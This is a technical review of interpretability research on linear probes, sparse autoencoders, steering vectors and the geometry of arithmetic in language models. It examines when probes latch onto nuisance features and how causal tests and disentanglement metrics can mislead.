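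*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a maximum-margin probe can rely on a nuisance even when the target's own features allow perfect accuracy. This happens when the nuisance agrees with the target in the examples closest to the boundary. For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation holds the opinion of the service and the second holds the opinion of the food. Reviews with faint opinions of the service lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those with strong ones lie at (2, −1) and (−2, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. Weights proportional to (2, 1) also classify them correctly, but with a margin of 1.34, so maximum-margin training selects them. The probe's score then responds half as strongly to food as to service.

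### Editing only the nuisance

Klein tests for this directly by editing the nuisance in a text and measuring how much the probe's score changes. This tests discriminant validity, because the score should not change when the target stays the same.

The restaurant reviews come from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a dataset built from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote each review to change one aspect, such as the food, and leave the rest the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five other workers labeled each text.

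A second experiment uses biographies of surgeons and nurses, with occupation as the target and gender as the nuisance. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, swapped the person's first name, pronouns and gendered nouns. The other two experiments use Amazon product reviews, with negative opinion as the target. The nuisance is negation in one ("doesn't work" becomes "fails") and whether the writer mentions themselves in the other ("Would recommend" becomes "I would recommend").

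Klein ran the texts through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it and trained 70 probes for each experiment and model, ten at each of seven layers. They were differences of means, logistic regressions with different penalties, and partial least squares, which builds a score from a few directions that vary with the label. By resampling the training texts, Klein made the nuisance agree with the target in 50%, 70% or 90% of them. The main measure is

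nuisance sensitivity = average change in score when N flips / average gap in score between the two classes of T

The gap comes from texts in which T and N are uncorrelated. The sensitivity is positive if the score moves in the direction expected from the correlation in the training data. For s₂, the change is α and the gap is 1, so the sensitivity is α.

Klein kept only the edits that two language models both accepted. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, show how much a score moves when neither T nor N changes. They typically shifted the score by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap.

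### Sensitivity at equal accuracy

The table gives the results for 90% agreement in training. A probe counts as equivalent to the best if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their AUROCs lies within ±0.01. The last column covers all probes within 0.05 of the best.

| Target and nuisance | Model | Probes equivalent to the best | Their nuisance sensitivity | Rank correlation of AUROC with sensitivity |
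|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 | −0.43 |
| | Gemma | 8 | 0.25 to 0.63 | −0.61 |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 |
| | Gemma | 61 | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Opinion, negation | Qwen | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.26 |
| | Gemma | 60 | 0.02 to 0.11 | −0.40 |
| Opinion, first person | Qwen | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 | −0.44 |
| | Gemma | 49 | 0.06 to 0.25 | 0.00 |

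For the most sensitive of the equivalent Qwen probes, rewriting only the food remarks moves the "service" score 83% of the way from one service class to the other. The best Qwen probe has an AUROC of 0.966. But when Klein tested the probes within 0.01 of that score on reviews that praise the food and criticize the service, or the reverse, their AUROC for service was only 0.44 to 0.69. The formula for s₂ suggests that this happens because the gap between the classes shrinks from 1 to 1 − α on such reviews. With α = 0.83, the gap is only 0.17, which noise can easily obscure.

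Testing whether the score responds to its target would not have exposed the problem, because the scores of all the near-best probes moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap when workers rewrote the service remarks instead. *CG-Probes* (2026) reports a test of this kind for probes that grade patients' queries, in which changing a query's grade moved the scores of two probes 3.7 and 6.2 times as much as paraphrasing the query did. That is good evidence that the scores track the grades, but the service probes would pass a similar comparison with placebo edits even though they also respond to food.

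Equivalence within 0.01 AUROC means less for the biographies. The best probe there scores 0.998, so the margin is five times its distance from a perfect score, and nearly every probe qualifies. A narrower comparison avoids this problem. Klein trained another logistic regression after projecting out the average difference that gender makes within each occupation. In Qwen, this probe's AUROC was within about 0.002 of the ordinary probe's, but its sensitivity to gender was 0.07 rather than 0.22.

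The biographies come from *Bias in Bios*, in which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of the edit test on occupation classifiers. Removing first names and swapping the other explicit gender words changed the predicted occupation for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. As they point out, this shows what a classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's words, not if the person were of the other gender. Even with names and pronouns deleted, a classifier could predict the person's gender with 68.2% accuracy. Klein's figures likewise measure only the effect of the words that the edits change, and the probes may also respond to other signs of gender.

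The rank correlations between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity range from −0.61 to 0.38, so accuracy is not a reliable guide to sensitivity. It is still somewhat informative for restaurant reviews, where the more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to food (the correlation is negative in both models). The correlation is clearly positive only for occupation and gender in Gemma. Many of the probes are variants of one method, so Klein treats the confidence intervals as descriptive.

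### The correlation in the training data

When the nuisance agreed with the target in only half of the training texts, most of the systematic effect disappeared. The near-best probes had sensitivities between −0.08 and 0.08 for the biographies and both kinds of Amazon edit, and between 0.02 and 0.28 for restaurant reviews in Qwen. Individual scores for those restaurant reviews still typically shifted by 0.25 in either direction, but the shifts largely canceled out. Placebo edits moved scores by only 0.06, although they also changed less of the text.

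In the Amazon reviews, the probes' dependence on first-person wording came from the training sample the researcher chose rather than from ordinary usage. First-person wording is about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), while negation appears in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones. If probes relied on a nuisance because it naturally accompanies the target, negation should affect them more. However, when the nuisance matched the target in 90% of training examples, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

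An occupation probe's response to gender is weak evidence that the model associates "nurse" with "female", because the response can come from the probe's training data. In the original biographies, 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women, so an ordinary sample has about the correlation that makes occupation probes respond to gender. All the probes for Qwen use the same frozen network, yet their sensitivities differ more than fourfold, and balanced training nearly eliminates the systematic response. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise found that probes often reach high accuracy by relying heavily on spurious correlations.

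A prompt's wording can be a nuisance too. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Each direction is the difference between mean activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël kept the tasks identical and combined six wordings of each kind. Directions from different wordings had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, while directions from two halves of the tasks with the same wording were almost identical. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the probe's score went from 0.94 to −0.82 when Noël changed only the wording of the ordinary-use prompts.

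### When the cosine predicts the leak

In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food have cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, even though Klein computed the food direction within each service class. For a difference-of-means probe, this overlap should produce nuisance sensitivity even without any correlation in training. If v_T and v_N are the mean differences for service and food, the probe's score is v_T·h. A food edit moves the activation by roughly v_N, and the service classes differ on average by v_T, so

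nuisance sensitivity ≈ v_T·v_N / v_T·v_T = cos(v_T, v_N) · ‖v_N‖ / ‖v_T‖

Klein found that the geometry predicted the sensitivity of these probes with an average error of 0.11. The prediction is rough, but it requires no edited texts.

Logistic regression was much less affected. With balanced training, the logistic probe that Klein selected for accuracy had a food sensitivity of 0.13 in Qwen and about 0 in Gemma. Model III of the two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. A difference-of-means score would be a + 0.8b, whereas the maximum-margin weights tilt so that b cancels out. This tilt makes the probe's score a cleaner measure of the target, but it also makes the weights misleading for steering.

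Cosines between whole texts have a related problem. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes researchers who treat the cosine distance between two documents as a measure of novelty or creativity. Suppose each document's vector is the sum of a concept part and a topic part, which are perpendicular. If the two documents' concept parts have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, but their topic parts are identical and have length 3, the cosine is 9/10. The documents look similar even though their concept parts have nothing in common. Li and colleagues suggest rewriting each text to remove the concept, scoring the rewrite and subtracting that score from the original's. This works only if the rewrite leaves the nuisance part, here the topic, unchanged. Ensuring this is also the main difficulty with Klein's edits.

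### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Researchers usually choose the probe with the highest AUROC on development data, texts used for neither training nor testing. Klein instead chose the one with the highest AUROC on only the development texts where the target and the nuisance disagree, which requires labels for the nuisance but no edits. On restaurant reviews, selecting probes this way lowered food sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 in Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.26 in Gemma. When the candidates also included probes trained after projecting out the nuisance, sensitivity fell to 0.34 in Qwen and 0.11 in Gemma, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.007 on average.

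Even after the reduction in Qwen, the "service" score still moves a third of the way between classes when only the food changes. The rule also fails to detect a score that measures only the nuisance with its sign reversed, which would rank these conflicting texts perfectly. Klein therefore uses the rule to compare probes that already predict the target well, not as a measure of validity.

### Changing the text is not changing the activation

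Klein's edits change the input without intervening on the network's computation. If a food edit changes the service score, the score depends on what the text says about food. The edits do not show whether later layers use the direction that the probe reads. Steering or ablating that direction would test this, and the result could differ between two probes with the same nuisance sensitivity.

Abraham and colleagues used edited reviews to measure changes in the output of a version of BERT trained to predict star ratings. Changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and making the same change to the service raised it by 1.42. Human ratings rose by 1.84 and 0.98. The model's output therefore depends on both aspects, but this doesn't show which internal directions produce the effect. Most of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested for estimating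 such effects, including one based on concept directions, did no better than a simple baseline that used the prediction for another review with similar labels.

### How far to trust the judges

Klein's measure depends on the edits changing only the nuisance, and the evidence that they do comes mostly from two language models acting as judges. The judges often disagreed, and their agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.06 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also written the edits to the biographies and Amazon reviews.

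For the restaurant reviews, the judges can be checked against crowdworkers' labels. In a sample that deliberately included many failed edits, the labels show that 94% of the pairs both judges accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all pairs. But the judges also rejected half of the correct pairs. In the main experiment, they accepted only 86 of the 210 food edits, and those 86 may not be typical. With the rejected edits included, the near-best Qwen probes had sensitivities of 0.61 to 1.15 instead of 0.46 to 0.89, so the filtering did not create the effect.

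For the other texts, Klein planted errors in edits that the judges had already accepted. At most 10% of reversed opinions, changed occupations and garbled texts got past both judges. For changes in the strength of an opinion, the figure was 16% to 18%, and gpt-oss-120b alone accepted more than half of these changes. Missing them is a particular problem for negation, because replacing "not good" with "bad" can make a review harsher. Two other language models reviewed 50 accepted negation edits and rated 12% and 22% of them wrong. The small sensitivities to negation are therefore hard to interpret.

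Some nuisances may be impossible to edit cleanly. Klein also tried replacing references to Muslims or LGBTQ people in online comments with references to Christians or straight people, with toxicity as the target. Both judges accepted only 13% of these swaps, mostly because the swap changed what the comment claimed. For example, a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple makes a different claim if the couple is straight. Klein reports these results only in an appendix.

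## Correlated concepts with known labels: separate features, overlapping effects

Klein controlled how often a nuisance agreed with the target but did not intervene on activations. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) controlled the correlation between concepts and also steered each concept to see whether the others changed. Each pair consists of two concepts that a text can express, such as a scientific topic and a positive tone.

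### Sentences with four labels

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar with fixed templates and word lists to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence is labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other), with 11 possible values in total. For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy.

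The researchers oversampled sentences that were both scientific and positive to set the correlation between these two values at levels from 0 to 0.9, and then at 1. They used the correlated sentences only to train the tools that extract features. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, kept their original weights, and the test sentences had no built-in correlations. The experiment therefore shows whether correlated data distort the extracted features, but not whether a language model trained on such data would link the concepts.

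The tools were linear probes and four kinds of SAE. The ReLU SAE is the standard type, which penalizes large coefficients. A Top-K SAE keeps only the k largest coefficients for each token. SpADE computes coefficients from distances, so it can represent concepts that a straight boundary can't separate. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from differences between the activations of two sentences.

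### MCC and DCI-ES

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single features match the concepts:

MCC = (1/n) · sum over the n concepts of correlation(best feature for the concept, concept)

The best feature is the one whose coefficient correlates most strongly with the concept in the training data. Mueller and colleagues then computed its correlation on the test sentences. For sentiment and domain, they did this for each value separately and averaged the results.

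Probes had the highest MCC until the training correlation reached about 0.9, though their scores began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5. The SSAE's score stayed about the same even at a correlation of 1. All the SAEs fell well short of a perfect MCC.

To find out why, Mueller and colleagues used DCI-ES, a set of scores from Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*. It starts with a table R, in which Rᵢⱼ is the importance of feature i for predicting concept j and each column adds up to 1. Dividing each row by its sum gives Pᵢⱼ. With K concepts and L features,

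disentanglement of feature i = 1 + sum over j of Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

completeness of concept j = 1 + sum over i of Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

Disentanglement is 1 if a feature helps to predict only one concept, and 0 if it is equally important for all. Completeness is 1 if only one feature helps to predict a concept. Suppose two features contribute equally to predicting sentiment and two others contribute equally to predicting domain. Each feature then has a disentanglement of 1, but each concept has a completeness of only 0.5. Informativeness measures how accurately a probe on all the features predicts a concept. Explicitness is high if a simple probe does as well as a complex one.

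All the SAEs had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over several features. Probe performance generally leveled off at about ten features.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, show that such scores can mislead. MCC can approach 1 for features that mix concepts if those concepts are highly correlated. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by using test sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. But features far outnumber concepts here, which can also inflate disentanglement scores for mixed features. The evidence for separate features is therefore weaker than the scores suggest.

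### Steering one concept and reading the others

If the features are separate, steering one should leave the other concepts alone. Mueller and colleagues took the best feature for each value, set its coefficient to five times its maximum in the training data, and let the computation continue. Probes on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every value. The result is a table with a row for each steered value and a column for each measured one. They summarize it with two ratios:

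selectivity = |change in the target| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|

independence = |change in the target| / sum of |changes in the target when steering other concepts' features|

A selectivity of 1 means that the feature moved its target as much as it moved all the values of the other three concepts combined. If it moved every value equally, selectivity would be between 0.11 and 0.14, because each value has seven to nine values of other concepts in the denominator. The averages were as follows:

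| SAE | Training correlation | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

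Steering usually raised the target, but it also moved other concepts. A selectivity of 0.25 implies that each unrelated value moved roughly half as much as the target. At the best average selectivity, 0.84, each moved about 15% as much. A few features were more selective, scoring up to 1.29.

The correlation in the SAE's training data does not explain these side effects. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average selectivity in four of the six comparisons and lowered it in the other two. Steering random features equally hard, as a baseline, would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the activation in general.

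The results could also depend on which features are chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that features that detect a concept in the input are often poor at producing it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen by their estimated effect on a final-layer probe. These features had larger effects but slightly lower selectivity.

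### Additive effects

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The change in a concept was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each feature alone (R² of 0.98 to 1.00). They conclude that the features operate in disjoint subspaces, but that this does not guarantee selective effects.

Additivity is weak evidence that the subspaces are disjoint, because in a linear computation the effects of any two directions add up, even if the directions are parallel. The result suggests that the final-layer probes respond almost linearly to these interventions. It does rule out interactions between features as an explanation of the side effects.

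The middle-layer probes give the stronger evidence that the concepts are separate. Each probe predicted its own concept almost perfectly and the others only at chance, so cross-decoding shows no association between the concepts. Steering one concept still affects other concepts, as in Model II of the two-dimensional example, where the later layers connect two perpendicular directions.

But the side effects may come from the steering directions rather than a link between the concepts in the model. An SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, and disentanglement depends on that activity. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction, which can overlap with other concepts' directions even if the feature is active for only one concept. Comparing the steering table with the cosines between decoder directions and the other concepts' directions would help separate these explanations.

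Some overlap may be unavoidable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that even logically independent concepts must interfere once they outnumber the model's dimensions. But this alone probably explains little of the overlap here, because random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, far too small for unrelated concepts to move half as much as the target.

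### When a probe reads the outcome

These experiments measure effects on a probe's score, not on the text the model would write. If a tense probe also responded to sentiment, a feature that affected only sentiment would appear to affect tense too. Mueller and colleagues checked for this by testing each final-layer probe on the other concepts, and its accuracy was at chance. They had also trained these probes on data in which the concepts were uncorrelated, which Klein found removes most of a probe's systematic response to a nuisance variable.

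This check supports trusting the probe on ordinary sentences, but less so on steered activations. Steering at five times the maximum can push an activation well outside the range on which the probe was trained and tested. It may move the activation far in a direction along which ordinary sentences barely vary, and accuracy on those sentences hardly constrains the probe's weights in that direction.

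The SSAE results show the problem most clearly. Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the final layer, which is also where the probes read. If they steered at that layer too, the model would do no further computation between the intervention and the measurement. The change in a probe's raw score would then be the inner product of its weights with the steering vector. That is a geometric measure like the cosine, and the effects would be additive by construction. The ReLU and Top-K results do not have this problem, because those SAEs were in the middle layers.

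A few samples of generated text support the intended effects. Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a box of pencils. When Mueller and colleagues steered it toward science, it wrote about a girl with congenital heart disease. These samples are too few to measure the side effects. Counting past-tense verbs in many texts steered toward science would test one side effect without a probe.

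### RAVEL

An earlier benchmark reads the outcome from the model's own answers. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested whether an intervention could change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, and leave its other attributes unchanged. Suppose a researcher runs Llama-2-7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and swaps in the continent feature from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". After the same swap in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". For each attribute,

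Cause = share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value

Iso = average share of swaps that leave each other attribute unchanged

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

The table shows the average Disentangle score, in percent, on entities and on prompt templates that Huang and colleagues did not use to find the features. Multi-task DAS trains a subspace for both goals, while ordinary DAS trains it only to change the target.

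| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would leave all the other attributes unchanged. The SAE was therefore no better than doing nothing by this measure, and even multi-task DAS was far from perfect.

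Swapping the continent subspace found by ordinary DAS also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Multi-task DAS removed most such side effects, so they came largely from the choice of subspace. But none of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. A side effect that persists when training penalizes it is better evidence of a link between the attributes in the model, although a different layer or a nonlinear method might still separate them. Mueller and colleagues did not train their features to avoid side effects, so their results cannot support this inference.

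### Steering vectors for competing targets

RAVEL requires other attributes to stay fixed, which doesn't suit targets that compete for the same answer. For instance, a more Kantian answer to a moral dilemma may well be less utilitarian. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, therefore compare each steering vector with one built in the same way for the competing target. They studied Kantian deontology, in which the rule behind an act makes it right or wrong, and act utilitarianism, in which only the act's effects on people's welfare matter.

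They built the vectors from layer 20 of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector is based on the difference between activations under an instruction to apply one framework and under a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. They then steered the models on new dilemmas, and another language model scored how far each answer applied each framework, from 0 to 1. The main measure is

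specificity = target's score with its own vector − target's score with the competitor's vector

averaged over the two frameworks. Xu and Sun set 1/12, or about 0.083, as the smallest useful difference. For comparison, they made the same calculation with instructions in the prompt instead of vectors, and repeated the experiment with optimistic and pessimistic tones.

| Specificity | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
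|---|---|---|---|
| Framework named in the prompt | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Framework vectors, main experiment | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Framework vectors, twice natural length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tone named in the prompt | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tone vectors, twice natural length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The models clearly distinguish the frameworks, because naming one in the prompt has a large and specific effect, but the vectors have almost no such effect. At the highest strength in the main experiment, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 5% to 31% of comparisons on the first eight dilemmas. This evidence doesn't depend on the scoring model, which is useful because a second scoring model's ratings of how Kantian the answers were agreed only weakly with the first's.

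The main experiment used weak steering, at most a sixth to a half of the natural length (the length of the average shift the instruction produces). Weak steering makes any difference between vectors small, so the results at twice the natural length are more informative. At that length, only the OLMo pair exceeded 1/12. Both OLMo vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more, and the steering degraded the answers beyond the limits Xu and Sun had set.

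The vectors behave alike because they are nearly parallel, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.90 between the frameworks. If we write two of them as s + d and s − d, where s is their average, then the part that distinguishes them, d, makes up only (1 − cosine)/2 of their squared length, or 5% to 8%. The shared part resembles the shift caused by telling the model to apply some unnamed ethical framework. The tone vectors have cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5, and steering with them had more specific effects.

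Here the cosine agrees with the causal effect, but the agreement is guaranteed in only one direction. If an output responds linearly to steering, with gradient g, the effects of two vectors of length 1 differ by at most

‖g‖ · √(2(1 − cosine))

Nearly parallel vectors must therefore have similar effects, but vectors with a low cosine can too. The perpendicular directions of Model II, for example, change the output equally.

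The overlap in Xu and Sun's result comes mainly from comparing each framework with a neutral instruction, so both vectors include the request to apply a framework. The result therefore does not show that the models associate Kantianism with utilitarianism. Similarly, a nurse vector made by comparing sentences about nurses with sentences that name no occupation would also represent having an occupation. Another occupation's direction is a better control for such a vector than a random direction.

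## Arithmetic: four tests on the same activations

When a model multiplies 23 by 17, the product of the units digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines the last digit of the answer, 391. A probe for the last digit can therefore succeed by reading the units product. The last digit does not determine the units product, because 1, 21 and 81 all end in 1. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) asked four questions about the same activations: whether a quantity can be decoded, what shape its values form, whether that shape belongs to the quantity or to a related one, and whether the model's answer depends on it. The first three concern quantities in the problem, and only the last, the causal test, involves the model's answer.

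### Numbers on a helix

The interest in shapes comes from earlier work on addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They modeled the activation at the token for a number a as a weighted sum of

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period T, these values trace a helix, which moves along a line while turning around a circle. The component with period 10 repeats with the units digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even numbers.

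To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number's token with the one the helix predicts for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for a reconstruction from the nine directions in which the activations vary most. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition, because the inserted activation contains only what the helix predicts. But for multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions (5.16 against 6.65), so it misses some of the structure.

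Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by rotating their helices, like the hands of a clock, to form a helix for the sum at the last token. They could not isolate the rotation, and the helix fitted Llama's last token less well. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a competing explanation, in which many neurons each apply a simple rule, such as responding to results in a certain range.

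### One digit through the four tests

Kumar and colleagues tested the same three models on addition and multiplication of numbers from 0 to 99. They read the activations at the final "=" token in five layers for 108 quantities, such as digits, carries and partial products. They repeated the analysis after removing the direction of the answer token and after scaling every activation to the same length. Each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing is a cell with its own verdicts.

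The test for whether the last digit of a product is decodable starts by averaging the activations for each of the ten digits. The activation for 23 × 17 = 391, for example, goes into the group for 1. The test then finds the directions along which the ten averages differ most, and keeps those where they vary more than in 99% of 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. These directions form the probe subspace. If at least one remains, the quantity counts as decodable, as the last digit does in all three models. The test sets no minimum accuracy on new problems.

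To find the shape, they compare six candidates, including a line, a circle and a helix, with a smooth cubic curve. For each one they compute the evidence, which is the probability of the observed activations averaged over the ways of placing and stretching the shape in the subspace. The evidence gap is

g = log evidence of the best shape − log evidence of the cubic curve

A shape qualifies if g is at least 5, meaning that the shape makes the activations about 150 times as probable as the cubic does. For quantities with six or fewer values, g must be at least 10. The fitted shape must also correlate with the quantity's values at 0.5 or more. For the last digit of a product, the best shape was a ribbon in GPT-J and Llama and a torus in Pythia. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes along its length, and a torus combines two circles with different periods.

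To decide whom the shape belongs to, they use lists, drawn up before the experiments, of the related quantities from which written arithmetic computes each one. For the last digit, the list includes both numbers, their units digits, the units product and the carry. They project the probe subspaces of all these quantities out of the activations, fit the shape again and compute

Δ = g before the removal − g after it

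The shape is "owned" if Δ is negative and "inherited" otherwise. The last digit inherited its shape in all 30 cells with a verdict, as expected. For example, the average activation for a last digit of 1 is a weighted average of the average activations for units products of 1, 21 and 81, so removing the directions of the units product also removes those of the last digit.

The causal test replaces the activation's component along the directions the shape occupies, of which there are at most five, with its average over all problems. The output counts as depending on the shape if the resulting change in the correct answer's logit differs by at least 0.5 from the change caused by deleting random subspaces of the same size. For the last digit, the average difference was −0.78 in GPT-J, −0.82 in Pythia and −0.40 in Llama, so by this standard the shape affects the answer in GPT-J and Pythia but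 not in Llama. The last digit is decodable and has a shape, but it inherits that shape.

### How many cells pass

The first row of the table covers unaltered activations, and the others combine all three kinds of preprocessing.

| Result | Cells |
|---|---|
| The quantity is decodable | 1,445 of 1,620 (89%) |
| A ribbon or torus has the highest evidence | 1,438 of 1,457 (99%) |
| The shape is owned | 253 of 1,330 (19%) |
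| The shape is inherited | 1,077 of 1,330 (81%) |
| All four criteria are met | 46 of 1,330 (3%) |

The decodability test excluded very few cells. Of the 175 that did not qualify, 155 had too few correctly answered problems to test, and only 20 failed. The probe subspaces for different quantities also overlap. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of pairs had a smallest principal angle more than 10° below the fifth percentile for random subspaces. One shared direction is enough to produce such a small angle, and the typical probe subspace has nine dimensions, so two quantities can overlap and still have separate directions. Some overlap is also inevitable when the quantities depend on the same digits.

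The 46 cells come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity, so they aren't 46 independent successes. Only five of those combinations pass under all three kinds of preprocessing. The small total doesn't show that the tests conflict. Of the 1,330 cells, about 32% reach the strictest grade for shape (which the full standard requires), 19% own their shape and 42% pass the causal test. If these results were unrelated, about 33 cells would pass all three, fewer than the 46 that did.

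Some thresholds are lenient. Lowering a logit by 0.5 divides the odds of that answer by 1.65, which would reduce a probability of 90% to about 85%. Among the twelve main quantities, six for each task, raising the threshold to 1 cuts the share of causally active cells from 46% to 20%. The threshold for shape is even easier to pass because evidence accumulates over thousands of problems. For the same quantities, the median gap for the best-supported shapes was 10,866, so a gap of 5 can reflect a tiny improvement in fit.

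The shape comparison shows that letting the radius vary improves on a helix with one period. It did not include Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, which has four periods, so it refines the helix account less than it might seem to. The ribbon's extra terms may partly make up for the missing periods. A torus with periods of 5 and 10, for example, uses only terms that the four-period helix already contains.

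### What ownership depends on

The 81% is not the share of shapes that disappear when the related quantities are removed, because an inherited shape can survive the removal. A shape whose evidence gap fell from 10,000 to 9,000, for example, would count as inherited but would still easily be selected. Among the main quantities, removal barely changed the average correlation between the shape and the quantity's values, for both owned and inherited shapes.

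The requirement for ownership is also unusual, because the evidence gap has to grow. If the removed directions all lie within the probe subspace, the gap grows when the deleted part fits the cubic curve better than the shape. That is far from showing that the shape belongs to one quantity.

The clearest example of an owned shape is the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J's addition at layer 20. Removing the subspaces for the separate digits deleted 70% of the variance within the probe subspace, yet the gap rose from 29,580 to 55,758. If the activation held only one component for each digit, removing them should have left almost nothing that varied with the sum. The remaining variation is good evidence that the model represents some combination of the digits, which may be their sum.

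Other verdicts depend heavily on the lists. In two-digit multiplication, the units partial product, the units column sum and the units running sum are the same number (21 in 23 × 17). The list for the partial product contains only the two units digits, so the verdict on its shape can be "owned". The lists for the column sum and the running sum contain the partial product, so the removal deletes the number itself and the verdict has to be "inherited". The same activations can give opposite verdicts on the same number, depending on which name it is tested under.

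Kumar and colleagues reached 217 verdicts on answer digits and carries, and in none of them did the digit or carry own its shape. Quantities that enter a column of the written calculation sometimes did own theirs. Much of this difference comes from lists that include the quantity that determines the digit or carry.

The digits of the two input numbers provide a check on the removal. The number 23 determines its digits, so deleting the subspace for the whole number should also delete the shapes of its digits. But 33 of 298 shapes for these digits were classified as owned. The most likely reason is that the removal was incomplete, because a probe subspace keeps only the directions that passed the shuffling test and leaves out values with too few problems.

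### Why a causal effect does not identify the quantity

Owned shapes passed the causal test in 41% of cells and inherited shapes in 42%. If a causal effect identified the quantity a shape belongs to, owned shapes should have passed more often. Deleting the directions for the last digit also damages the activation's information about the units product, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the two the answer depended on.

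But the causal test deletes the original shape, including everything it shares with related quantities, so the nearly equal rates do not show that ownership is irrelevant to whether the model uses a shape. Among the main quantities, removing the related subspaces took away 85% of the variance for owned shapes and 89% for inherited ones, so the ablations mostly deleted shared information in both groups. Deleting only the remainder would test whether the model uses the part specific to one quantity.

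The ablation doesn't test the shape itself either, because a ribbon and a cubic curve that occupied the same directions would give identical results. On average, deleting the whole probe subspace lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, and deleting the shape's five directions lowered it by 7.7, or 61% as much. But five directions are more than half of a typical nine-dimensional probe subspace. As in the date experiments, the random controls remove very little of the activation, so random directions from within the probe subspace would be a better comparison.

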